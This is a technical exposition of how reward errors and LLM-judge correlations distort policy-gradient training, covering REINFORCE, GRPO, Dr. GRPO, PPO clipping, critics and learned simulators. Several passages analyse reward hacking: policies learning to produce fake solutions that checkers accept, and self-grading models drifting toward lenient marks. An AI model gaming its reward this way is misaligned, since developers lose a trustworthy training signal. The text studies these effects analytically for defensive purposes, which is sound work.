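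More accurate rewards usually cost more, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between accuracy and quantity. Let $C$ be the cost of marking one episode, $\sigma_\eta^2(C)$ the noise variance at that price, and $M$ the budget. The budget pays for $K=M/C$ episodes, and the noise term in Theorem 2 becomes

$$\frac{C\,\sigma_\eta^2(C)\,H\,W^2}{M(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Only $C\,\sigma_\eta^2(C)$ depends on the price. Corollary 2 of Timor and colleagues therefore says to choose the price at which cost times noise variance is smallest. They work out three cases:

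| Noise variance at price $C$ | Cost times variance | What to buy |
|---|---|---|
| $A\,C^{-p}$ | $A\,C^{1-p}$ | The best labels if $p>1$, the cheapest if $p<1$ |
| $\sigma_0^2\,(1-C/C_{\max})$ | $\sigma_0^2\,C\,(1-C/C_{\max})$ | Either the cheapest or the best |
| $\sigma_{\text{floor}}^2+A/C$ | $\sigma_{\text{floor}}^2\,C+A$ | The cheapest |

In the first case, price makes no difference when $p=1$. This happens when a developer averages the marks of several independent annotators, since three annotators cost three times as much as one and cut the variance to a third. In the second case, labels become perfect at a finite price $C_{\max}$, and the worst choice is to pay half that price. In the third, some noise remains at any price, so it is better to buy more episodes and average the noise out. The corollary counts only the cost of marking, but generating each episode also takes computing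 time, which limits how cheap the labels should be.

The rule is misleading if cheap labels are also biased. The mean squared error is then

$$\frac{C}{M}\,V(C)+\|\nabla B_C\|^2,$$

where $V(C)$ is the variance of one episode's estimate and $B_C$ is the bias return of labels at price $C$. A larger budget reduces only the first term. In the two-step example, an accurate checker gives one episode's estimate a variance of 0.0234, so nine episodes bring its mean squared error down to 0.0026. This is already less than the biased checker's 0.0028 with unlimited episodes. If accurate marks cost 130 times as much, the biased checker is the better buy while the budget covers at most eight accurate episodes, and the worse buy from nine on.

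That price ratio comes from *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), in which Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues estimated that a human-labelled preference example costs about \$1.30, while one that language models write and label costs about one cent. They trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on equal budgets of each kind of data, first on the preferred answers and then with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a policy to preference pairs without a separate reward model. On a helpfulness test, the synthetic data did at least as well as the human data at every matched budget, up to \$1,000, but most of its benefit came from the first few hundred dollars. The best human data kept improving the models, and at \$13,000 it overtook the synthetic peak for two of the three. In summarisation, the human data never caught up with the synthetic data.

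The helpfulness curves seem to reach a bias floor, but the experiment cannot confirm this. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that helpfulness levelled off with synthetic data because one small model generated all of it, so further examples added little new. A language model also judged the results, and any preferences it shares with the model that supplied the labels would raise the synthetic data's scores.

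Biased labels can still be useful alongside a small set of trusted ones. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on a mixture of human and synthetic preferences, weighting each example by how it affected performance on a trusted set. The weighted mixture did better than both the human data alone and the same mixture with equal weights.

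### When random-looking errors are systematic

A judge's mistakes can look like noise because they cancel across answers, but any mistake the judge repeats on the same answer is part of $b$. More episodes will not remove the effect of these repeated mistakes if the overrated answers share a feature that the policy can learn to produce.

Using several judges reduces the bias to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose nine judges in the two-step problem each accept one fake solution in five. If they err independently, a majority vote accepts only about 2% of fakes, which cuts $w$ from 0.2 to 0.02 and $\nabla B$ in the same proportion. If they all accept the same fakes, the majority still accepts 20%. Averaging the nine marks instead of voting leaves $w$ at 0.2 in both cases, because averaging can reduce the variation in the marks but doesn't change their expected value.

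Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express this by splitting judge $j$'s error on an answer into a part $h$ that all judges share and a part $u_j$ of its own. If the parts are independent, the average of $n$ judges has an error whose variance across answers is

$$\mathrm{Var}(h)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u_j)}{n}.$$

For a single prompt, $\nabla B$ is a covariance with the score, so its squared length is at most this variance times the mean squared length of the score. Adding judges lowers that limit, but not below the value set by the shared part.

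A standard formula from survey sampling converts the correlation between judges into a number of independent votes. If $n$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, the panel is worth

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges, and no panel with that correlation can be worth more than $1/\rho$. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine models from seven families, which had to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, against about 94% expected from independent judges and 71.8% for the best single model.

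People share mistakes too. Kohli's corresponding figures for human annotators range from 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes across three datasets. However, the reference answer was the majority view of 100 annotators, so a mistake that most people make counted as correct. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing forecasts, which can be checked against what happened. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

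Asking the same model several times helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a small Qwen model's accuracy on one benchmark rose from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Repeated votes average out the randomness in a model's answers but don't correct the mistakes it makes consistently.

More accurate LLM judges make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes overlap more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this pattern across several hundred models, and it holds for much newer ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of which of two answers is better. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. The errors of five weaker open-weight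 models had a correlation of only 0.20. A mixed panel of eleven strong and weak judges was equivalent to 3.8 independent ones, but its majority vote was right slightly less often than that of the three strong models (91.5% against 93.3%), so greater independence does not always make up for lower accuracy.

A formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, makes this trade-off explicit. If two judges accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, both accept the same false claim at the rate

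$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two judges each accept 20% of fakes, the chance that both accept the same fake is 4% if they are independent and 13% if their correlation is 0.56. Gorbett and colleagues tested the common advice to pair models from different families. They trained simple classifiers to read truth judgements from the internal activations of 15 open-weight models. With one type of classifier, pairing across families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the rate rose slightly.

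Judges may make the same mistake because of their instructions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 errors that a specialised judging model had made with high confidence, and each of three language models repeated 80 or 81 of them. One explanation discussed in the paper is that the written criterion clearly supported one answer but the human label was different. Any judge that followed the criterion would then make the same mistake, whatever its training.

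Agreement between judges cannot reveal an error they all share. Afrin and Shihab prove this by adding any function of the answer to its true quality and subtracting the same function from every judge's error. The scores don't change, so no statistic computed from them can distinguish the two cases. Distinguishing them requires outside evidence, such as answers of known quality, or a further assumption about the errors.

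Logic can supply part of that evidence. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so two models that each accept both share an error. The check misses a shared error if both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are then consistent.

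## Training algorithms for which the identity is not exact

REINFORCE follows $\nabla J+\nabla B$ exactly on average, but most training algorithms alter its estimator to reduce variance or to get several updates from each batch of episodes. Some of these changes make the update non-additive, meaning that the update from $\tilde r$ is no longer the sum of the updates computed separately from $r$ and $b$. Others keep it additive, but the part from $b$ differs from $\nabla B$ and may not be the gradient of any function.

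### The missing discount factor

Without the outer factor $\gamma^t$, which Timor and colleagues and many implementations omit, the expected update is

$$F(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,\tilde G_t\Big].$$

Without the outer factor $\gamma^t$, the update is still additive, because $\tilde G_t$ is the true return plus the errors still to come, but it gives too much weight to actions late in the episode. In the two-step example with $\gamma=0.5$, the program reaches $s_2$ one step into the episode, so omitting the factor doubles the $\theta_2$ component. The bias contributes $(0.0375,\,-0.075)$ instead of $\nabla B=(0.0375,\,-0.0375)$, and the true reward contributes $(0.0625,\,0.125)$ instead of $(0.0625,\,0.0625)$. If the two states shared a single parameter, the shift would be the sum of the bias components, which is $-0.0375$ instead of the correct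 value of zero.

The bias's contribution is also no longer a gradient. At $\theta=0$, the derivative of its first component with respect to $\theta_2$ is $-0.01875$, and the derivative of its second with respect to $\theta_1$ is $-0.0375$. These would be equal if the contribution were a gradient. They differ by $(1-\gamma)\,\sigma'(\theta_1)\,\sigma'(\theta_2)$, which is positive for every $\gamma<1$ and every $\theta$, so no objective has $F$ as its gradient, even in a small region of parameter space. Nota and Thomas used the same test on this problem with an accurate reward.

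Nota and Thomas constructed a problem in which the update without the outer factor leads to the worst possible policy. A single parameter sets the probability $p$ of choosing $a_1$ in every state. At the first step, $a_1$ earns 1 and $a_2$ earns −1. At the second, $a_1$ earns −2 and leads to a reward of 100, while $a_2$ earns 2 and leads to −100. They set $\gamma=0$, so the discounted return counts only the first reward, and its gradient, $2p(1-p)$, favours $a_1$. Without the outer factor, the second step adds $-4p(1-p)$ to the update. The sum is negative for every $p$, so the policy moves towards always choosing $a_2$, which gives the lowest possible return with or without discounting. According to Nota and Thomas, similar examples exist for $\gamma=0.99$ if episodes are long enough.

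Nota and Thomas also reviewed the eight policy-gradient algorithms in stable-baselines, a popular software library. All eight omit the factor, and only one of the eight accompanying papers mentions it. Two of the papers wrongly present the resulting update as the gradient of the expected return. In an October 2026 revision, Nota and Thomas stress that their theorem covers only the plain update on episodes from the current policy. Several of the eight algorithms also change the update in other ways, so the theorem does not apply to them directly.

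The problem disappears when $\gamma=1$ or the episode has one step, as in most language-model training. It also disappears if the program discounts every reward according to its distance from the start of the episode. *On the Second-Order Convergence of Biased Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Mu and Klabjan, 2024) analyses an estimator of this kind, which includes both discount factors and is unbiased for the finite-horizon return.

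When $\gamma$ is close to 1, the update without the factor is close to the gradient of the undiscounted return. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (Nota, 2022) showed that the error is at most a constant times $1-\gamma$. The proof works for any bounded reward, including $\tilde r$, so the policy approximately climbs the undiscounted version of $J+B$. In the two-step example, the undiscounted bias return has the gradient $(0.075,\,-0.075)$. The bias contributes $(0.0375,\,-0.075)$ to the update at $\gamma=0.5$ and $(0.07425,\,-0.075)$ at $\gamma=0.99$. Nota also proved that the parameters approach stationary points of the undiscounted return if $\gamma$ rises to 1 fast enough as the step size falls.

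*Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* (2025) proves that tabular policies, which have separate parameters for every state, reach the best discounted return even without the factor. With a biased reward, they would therefore reach the maximum of $J+B$. Omitting the factor does harm when states share parameters, as they do in a neural network. *Revisiting Estimation Bias in Policy Gradients for Deep Reinforcement Learning* analyzes a case in which the program must take different actions in two successive states that it can barely tell apart. Without the factor, it earns $4\gamma/(1+\gamma)^2$ of the best achievable return, which is 89% at $\gamma=0.5$ and 99.7% at $\gamma=0.9$.

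The paper also tested the omission on simulated robots. Plain gradient ascent did much worse without the factor, but a smaller learning rate, an adaptive optimiser such as RMSProp or Adam, or a KL penalty each removed most of the difference. This may explain why so many programs work well without the factor. None of these changes removes the reward bias, and neither would the correct discounting.

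### Dividing by the standard deviation

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), is a widely used algorithm for training language models to reason. It samples $n$ answers to each prompt and gives answer $i$ the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{\tilde r_i-m}{S},$$

where $m$ is the mean and $S$ the standard deviation of the $n$ rewards. The advantage then multiplies the answer's score. The group mean takes the place of a separate network for predicting rewards, which saves memory, as Lambert notes.

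Subtracting the mean does no harm, although $m$ includes the reward of the answer itself. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that the result is $(n-1)/n$ times the result of subtracting the mean of the *other* answers, which is a valid baseline. So without the division the expected update is exactly

$$\frac{n-1}{n}\big(\nabla J+\nabla B\big).$$

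*Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) derives the same factor for right-or-wrong rewards. A slightly larger learning rate makes up for it.

Dividing by $S$ breaks additivity, because $S$ depends on both the true reward and the bias. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, only the first is correct, and the checker scores the third 0.8 too high. In a large group, the advantages are as follows.

| Answer | Probability | $r$ | $b$ | Advantage from $r$ | Advantage from $\tilde r$ | Change | $b$ minus its mean |
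|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.73 | −0.27 | −0.2 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | −1.00 | −1.70 | −0.70 | −0.2 |
| Third | 0.25 | 0 | 0.8 | −1.00 | 0.24 | 1.24 | 0.6 |

The advantages are not additive. If they were, the change would equal the centred bias in the last column, perhaps multiplied by a constant, and the first two answers would change equally because they have the same bias. Instead, the second answer's advantage falls more than twice as much as the first's, because the bias also lowers the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.41. Dividing by a smaller number makes the true reward's part of every advantage 21% larger, on top of the shift from the bias itself.

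All the advantages for a single prompt share the same divisor, so in a large group the update is $(\nabla J+\nabla B)/S$, which points in the same direction as $\nabla J+\nabla B$. *SocialRL* (2026) proves a version of this for multi-turn conversations and finds that the remaining error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

With many prompts, the direction changes too, because each prompt has its own divisor. For right-or-wrong marks, $S=\sqrt{m(1-m)}$ in a large group, where $m$ is the probability that the checker accepts an answer, which is the prompt's own value of $J+B$. Bay and Yearick, building on earlier work, note that dividing the gradient of $m$ by $S$ gives the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{m}$. GRPO therefore follows the gradient of the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{J+B}$ over prompts, not of the average of $J+B$. This function is steep when $J+B$ is near 0 or 1, so very hard and very easy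 prompts count for more. Bay and Yearick calculated that, in a set of 215,608 mathematics problems, the division raises the share of the gradient's weight on such problems from 13.9% to 24.7%.

An error in the reward can therefore change a prompt's weight. A problem that the policy solves 5% of the time has a weight of $1/S=4.6$. If the checker wrongly accepts enough other answers to raise the acceptance rate to 50%, the weight falls to 2. The true gradient for this problem then counts less than half as much as it should, and the update also pushes the policy towards the wrongly accepted answers. When the training reward can take more than two values, $m$ no longer determines $S$, and the update is generally not a gradient.

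Zero-mean reward noise is no longer harmless either, because noise with variance $\sigma_\eta^2$ raises the squared divisor from $S^2$ to $S^2+\sigma_\eta^2$. On a prompt that the policy solves half the time, noise of variance 0.36 would cut the expected update to 64% of its noise-free size. If some types of prompt have noisier rewards than others, the policy learns less from those prompts, and drawing more samples does not correct this.

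Groups in practice are small, often with 8 or 16 answers, which distorts the weights further. Bay and Yearick calculate that with $n=8$ and a success rate of 5%, the expected update is 54% of its large-group value. Many such groups contain no correct answer, so all the advantages are zero. Bay and Yearick report that in the same set of problems, all eight answers get the same mark in 44% of groups. DAPO, another variant, discards these groups and samples new ones, which changes the weights of the prompts again. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that among the groups that remain, the estimated advantage of a correct answer is wrong on average, for instance too high on very easy prompts. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales this error but does not remove it.

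The division can also change the policy that training settles on. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studies rewards that include a bonus for answers that differ from the rest of the group. In one problem with groups of four, the policy should settle at a value of 0.875 without the division and 0.686 with it. A 9-billion-parameter model trained with the division settled at 0.695.

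### Variants without the division

The simplest remedy is to leave out the division. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduced Dr. GRPO, which does this and also removes a second normalisation that divides each answer's contribution by its length in tokens. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) lists two other algorithms that leave out the division, GPG and AAPO.

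Dividing by length keeps the update additive for a given baseline, but it gives reward errors more weight in shorter answers. If two wrong answers have the same negative advantage, the update discourages a 1,000-token answer a tenth as strongly as a 100-token answer. An undeserved bonus likewise has ten times the effect on the shorter answer. The expected update is therefore not $\nabla J$ even when the reward is accurate. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with standard GRPO wrote longer and longer answers, while training with Dr. GRPO made incorrect answers substantially shorter.

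The gain in accuracy seems to be smaller. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared the variants on school mathematics with a model of about a billion parameters. After 80 steps, two runs of Dr. GRPO scored 52.9% and 54.4%, against 52.6% for standard GRPO. The average gain over standard GRPO is smaller than the gap between the two Dr. GRPO runs. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that Dr. GRPO's gradients have a higher variance. Still, someone who wants to predict the effect of a reward error has good reason to use Dr. GRPO, because its expected update is a constant times $\nabla J+\nabla B$ as long as the answers come from the current policy.

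### Reused samples and clipping

Generating answers is expensive, so many programs take several steps on each batch. After the first step, the policy has changed and the answers come from an older policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) explains the usual correction, which weights each sample by the ratio of its current probability to its old one. For a whole answer, the ratio is

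$$u=\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}.$$

Since $\pi_{\text{old}}(y)\,u=\pi_\theta(y)$, the average over old answers, weighted by $u$, equals the average over new ones. The identity therefore still holds for reused answers if the program keeps the full ratio $u$ and does not normalise the rewards.

Programs often use a separate ratio for each action or token, which corrects for the change in the action's probability but not for the change in the probability of reaching the state. Suppose a batch in the two-step problem comes from a policy that attempts half the problems, and earlier steps on the batch have raised the current policy's rate to 60%. Only half the episodes in the batch reach $s_2$, so the bias contributes 17% less to the $\theta_2$ component than it would in fresh episodes. The update remains additive, but it no longer matches $\nabla J+\nabla B$ for the current policy.

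Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from which GRPO descends, also limits how far the policy can move on one batch. In the form given in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), each answer contributes

$$\min\big(uA,\ \mathrm{clip}(u,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),$$

where the clip function replaces a ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ by the nearest limit. The contribution stops changing, and its gradient becomes zero, when a favoured answer has become more than $1+\varepsilon$ times as likely or a disfavoured one less than $1-\varepsilon$ times as likely.

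So the size of the gradient depends on the sign of the advantage, which a reward error can reverse. In the table above, the third answer has an advantage of −1 with the true reward and 0.24 with the training reward. Suppose $\varepsilon=0.2$ and earlier steps on the batch have raised the answer's probability from 0.25 to 0.32, so that $u=1.28$. With the true reward, the answer's gradient would be $-1.28$ times its score, which would lower the probability. With the training reward, the gradient is zero, and the difference between the two gradients can't be calculated from $b$ alone.

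Bay and Yearick point out that clipping has no effect on the first step of each batch, when every ratio is 1. Without group normalisation, the identity is exact for that step. On later steps, clipping can limit how much the probability of an overrated answer rises, but only until the next batch, which starts from the new policy with every ratio at 1. A reward error that persists from batch to batch can therefore still change the policy a great deal.

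Adaptive optimisers such as RMSProp and Adam divide each component of the gradient by a running measure of its recent size, so the step is not additive even when the gradient is. In the two-step example, the exact gradients are $(0.0625,\,0.0625)$ for the true reward and $(0.1,\,0.025)$ for the training reward. The optimiser's first step would be practically the same for both, because it rescales every component to the same size and all four are positive. The bias would affect the steps only later, as the gradients change. The rescaled step is zero only where the gradient is zero, so with exact gradients the optimiser can still settle only at stationary points of $J+B$.

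### A learned critic

Actor-critic algorithms train a second model, the critic, to predict the return from each state. The critic learns from the training rewards, so if its predictions are perfect, they include the expected future errors in those rewards, and the identity still holds.

An imperfect critic causes no bias if the algorithm uses it only as a baseline. But many algorithms also use the critic in place of the rewards that have not arrived yet, and multiply the score at step $t$ by

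$$\tilde r(s_t,a_t)+\gamma\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat V(s_t),$$

where $\hat V$ is the critic's prediction. Let $e(s)$ be the amount by which the prediction is too high in state $s$. The error in the last term, $e(s_t)$, averages out because it does not depend on the action. The error in the middle term does not, and it adds

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{t+1}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,e(s_{t+1})\Big]$$

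to $\nabla J+\nabla B$. Mu and Klabjan call the critic's approximation a second source of bias in the gradient. They prove that a policy can still reach an approximate local maximum if an inner loop trains the critic enough between policy updates. With a biased reward, the maximum would be one of the return under $\tilde r$.

A critic can temporarily hide the effect of a reward error. Suppose a developer in the two-step problem first trains the critic on accurate marks, so that it predicts 0.5 at $s_2$, and then switches to the faulty checker. The correct prediction for the training reward is 0.8, because half the answers are fakes that earn 0.6. The first component of the update, which depends on the critic, starts at the true gradient of 0.0625 and rises to 0.1 as the critic learns about the extra reward for fakes. The second component is 0.025 from the start, because the reward at $s_2$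 arrives immediately. The program would therefore seem at first to attempt the right number of problems, and the excess would appear only later, although the checker had not changed.

If the critic fits a weighted sum of fixed features by least squares, its predictions are linear in the rewards, so the update for a given set of episodes remains additive. However, the part due to $b$ need not equal $\nabla B$. If the critic is a neural network, the update is not additive in general.

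### Rewards that depend on the policy's parameters

When the reward error itself depends on $\theta$, the extra term in $\nabla B$ comes from the product rule. For a single answer to a prompt,

$$\nabla B=\sum_y\nabla\pi_\theta(y)\,b_\theta(y)+\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla b_\theta(y).$$

REINFORCE estimates the first sum and omits the second, which is $\mathbb{E}[\nabla b_\theta]$. The multi-step derivation is the same, except that discounted visit frequencies replace $\pi_\theta(y)$.

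A KL penalty inside the reward adds $b_\theta(y)=-\lambda\log\big(\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$ to it. The reference model is fixed, so $\nabla b_\theta(y)=-\lambda\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)$, which averages to zero over samples from $\pi_\theta$. The omitted part of the gradient is therefore zero, and REINFORCE follows the exact gradient of the penalised objective even though the penalty depends on $\theta$.

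GRPO usually places the penalty in the loss instead of the reward, as Lambert notes, and this reverses the problem. The program now differentiates the penalty on the sampled answers but ignores how $\theta$ affects which answers it samples. If the loss contained the plain log-ratio, its average gradient would be zero and the penalty would do nothing on average. *DeepSeekMath* and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* use another formula for the divergence, and the penalty adds

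$$\lambda\Big(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}-1\Big)\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)$$

to the gradient. Averaged over answers from the current policy, this is $\lambda\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)$. It still pulls the policy towards the reference model, but it is the gradient of a penalty on the divergence with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi_\theta$ exchanged.

Rewards that come from the policy itself are more varied. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic checkers, mentions rewards based on the policy's own majority vote and on the probability the policy assigns to a reference answer. Small differences in the formula can matter, as with a bonus for confidence. If the bonus is the logarithm of the answer's probability, the omitted part is again the average score, which is zero. If the bonus is the probability itself, then $B=\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)^2$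 and the two parts of $\nabla B$ are equal. REINFORCE omits one of them, so it follows $\nabla J+\tfrac12\nabla B$, as if the bonus were half as large.

With a majority vote over a very large group, the reward is 1 for the most common answer and 0 for the others. Unless there is a tie, a small change in $\theta$ does not change which answer is most common, so the omitted part is zero. The identity holds until another answer becomes the most common, and then $b$ changes abruptly.

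When a model grades its own answers, the part of the gradient that REINFORCE omits points towards more generous grading. Suppose a third parameter in the two-step problem controls the checker, so that a fake earns $w=\sigma(\theta_3)$. At $w=0.6$, the derivative of $B$ with respect to $\theta_3$ is $\gamma p(1-q)\,w(1-w)=0.03$. REINFORCE's estimate for $\theta_3$ is zero because this parameter has no effect on the program's actions. The program therefore learns to write more fakes but not to mark them more generously. If a developer differentiated through the checker to obtain the full gradient of $J+B$, the problem would get worse because the program would learn to do both.

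In a real language model, the same weights produce and grade the answers, so an update that changes how the model writes may also make its grading stricter or more lenient. The first sum omits this effect, so the identity cannot predict it.

### Episodes from a learned simulator

When a policy trains in a learned simulator, the identity holds inside the simulator. If $\hat J$ and $\hat B$ are the expected sums of $r$ and $b$ over simulated episodes, the policy follows $\nabla\hat J+\nabla\hat B$. Its distance from the true gradient is

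$$\nabla\hat J+\nabla\hat B-\nabla J=\big(\nabla\hat J-\nabla J\big)+\nabla\hat B.$$

The bracket is the effect of the simulator on the true reward. The last term is the effect of the reward bias, weighted by how often the *simulated* program reaches each state. For the simulator that wrongly ends one attempt in five, the bracket is $(-0.0125,\,-0.0125)$ and the last term is $(0.03,\,-0.03)$. The simulator's mistake makes the reward bias's effect 20% smaller here because the program reaches the faulty reward less often. A simulator's mistake could also make the effect larger. If a simulator often produces states that are rare in reality, a reward model may have been trained on few examples of them, and its errors there would be weighted by how often they occur in the simulator.

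Timor and colleagues also bound the combined effect on the return. For deterministic policies and environments and an infinite horizon, the return that the simulator predicts differs from the true one by at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma L_r(1+L_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)\big(1-\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi)\big)}\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}.$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}$ is the largest reward error and $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$ is the largest error in the predicted next state. The constants $L_r$, $L_\pi$ and $L_f$ limit how fast the reward, the action and the next state can change as their inputs change. The formula requires $\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi)<1$ so that a small difference between the simulated and real states does not keep growing. A reward error affects only the step where it occurs, but an error in the next state also affects the steps that follow, so the coefficient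 of $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$ can be larger. With $\gamma=0.9$, $L_r=1$ and $L_f=L_\pi=0.5$, the coefficients are 10 for $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}$ and about 42 for $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$.

Timor and colleagues tested the bound on 525 artificial problems. It held in all of them, but in the median case it was about 65 times the actual difference. The bound also applies to the return of a fixed policy, not to the gradient. A simulator can predict that return accurately and still mispredict the effect of changing the policy.

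## Reward biases that do not change what is learned

Reward errors of any size leave the expected REINFORCE update unchanged throughout training if $\nabla B(\theta)=0$ at every $\theta$. This means that every policy the parameters can express has the same bias return $B(\theta)$. Individual actions may still have very different errors, as long as the expected discounted sum of those errors is the same under every such policy.

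Whether a biased reward changes what is learned depends on what the policy can do. For example, if a checker gives extra reward for solutions written in French, the extra reward has no effect on a policy that can write only English, but it would affect one that can write both.

### An unchanged best policy is not enough

A weaker condition is that the policy with the highest true return also has the highest training return. The faulty checker in the two-step problem meets it whenever $w<1$. The shifted objective is

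$$J+B=\gamma p\,\big(w+(1-w)q\big),$$

which is largest when the program attempts every problem and solves it properly, just as $J$ is. But the path to that policy is different, because the push towards proper solutions is only $1-w$ times as strong.

The checker also changes the ranking of other policies. With $\gamma=0.5$, a program that attempts every problem and solves 30% of them properly has a true return of 0.15. A program that attempts half the problems and solves 80% of those properly has a true return of 0.20. Their training returns are 0.36 and 0.23, so the worse program scores higher in training.

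This matters if training cannot reach the best policy. Suppose skipping earned a true reward of 0.3 and the program could not improve its solutions, so that $q$ stayed at 0.5. An attempt would then have a true return of 0.25 and a training return of 0.4, so the program should skip every problem, but training would teach it to attempt them all. If the program could learn to solve problems properly, attempting them would be best under both rewards.

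Other errors have a small effect instead of none. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, call an error benign if its effect on training is negligible, and prove that reward errors on answers the starting policy rarely produces are benign. In their theorem, the maximum probability that the starting policy can give these answers shrinks exponentially with training time. An error with $\nabla B=0$ everywhere has no effect however long training runs.

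### A constant error and the length of episodes

Suppose the checker adds the same amount $c$ to every reward. If every episode has $H$ steps, then $B=c\,(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{H-1})$ for every policy, so the error does not change what is learned. In the simplest case, a language model writes one answer per prompt, and $B=c$.

The constant matters when the program can affect the length of the episode. In the two-step problem, a program that skips collects $c$ once, and a program that attempts the problem collects it twice. The bias return and its gradient are

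$$B=c\,(1+\gamma p),\qquad \nabla B=\big(c\,\gamma p(1-p),\ 0\big).$$

The bias therefore rewards staying in the episode when $c$ is positive and leaving it when $c$ is negative. Adding the true return gives $J+B=c+\gamma p\,(q+c)$, so attempting a problem increases this sum only if $q+c>0$. If $c$ is below $-1$, the best policy under the training reward is to skip at once, even for a program that would solve every problem.

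A smaller penalty can still push the early updates in the wrong direction. With $c=-0.6$ and $p=q=0.5$, the $\theta_1$ component is $-0.0125$ instead of 0.0625, so the program at first learns to attempt fewer problems. The component becomes positive once the program properly solves more than 60% of the problems it attempts.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which examines reward functions written by language models, warns that a bonus given at every step can favour longer episodes. Giving the bonus only once, when the program reaches a milestone, stops it from accumulating but can still change which episodes receive the most reward.

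Rewards learned from human comparisons are especially prone to this problem because the comparisons do not determine the constant. Annotators in robotics and games often compare two short segments of behaviour with the same number of steps. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted preference depends only on the difference between the segments' total rewards. Adding $c$ to every step changes both totals by the same amount, so the model fits the data equally well. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* that when episodes vary in length, this arbitrary constant can determine whether ending an episode is desirable.

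They studied the effect in small grid worlds without discounting. A computer generated the preferences according to how far each segment fell short of the best possible behaviour. A function fitted perfectly to such preferences would give the best action in every state a score of zero, and using it as the reward would preserve the best policies. But a fitted function has errors, and their effect depends on loops, sequences of steps that return to their starting state. If some loop has a positive total score, the program can collect unlimited reward by repeating it, so it avoids ending the episode. If every loop has a negative total, the program ends the episode even when it should continue.

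Knox and colleagues used the sign of the best loop's total to predict when training on the learned scores would do worse than choosing the highest-scoring action in each state. The prediction was highly accurate over 1,080 runs.

One remedy is to make all episodes the same length by adding steps after the end, and to give the constant reward in those steps too. In the two-step problem, every episode would then receive $c(1+\gamma)$ from the constant. For learned rewards, Knox and colleagues instead fixed the reward after the end at zero and included segments that continue past the end in the comparisons, so that the scores of ordinary steps are learned relative to a known zero. This greatly improved the policies trained on the learned scores in 30 random grid worlds. The best score in each state moved closer to zero but did not reach it, and Knox and colleagues warn that an arbitrary incentive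 to end or prolong episodes often remains.

### Potential-based shaping

Developers sometimes add rewards to speed up learning, a practice called reward shaping, but the results can be bad. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), describe an experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point.

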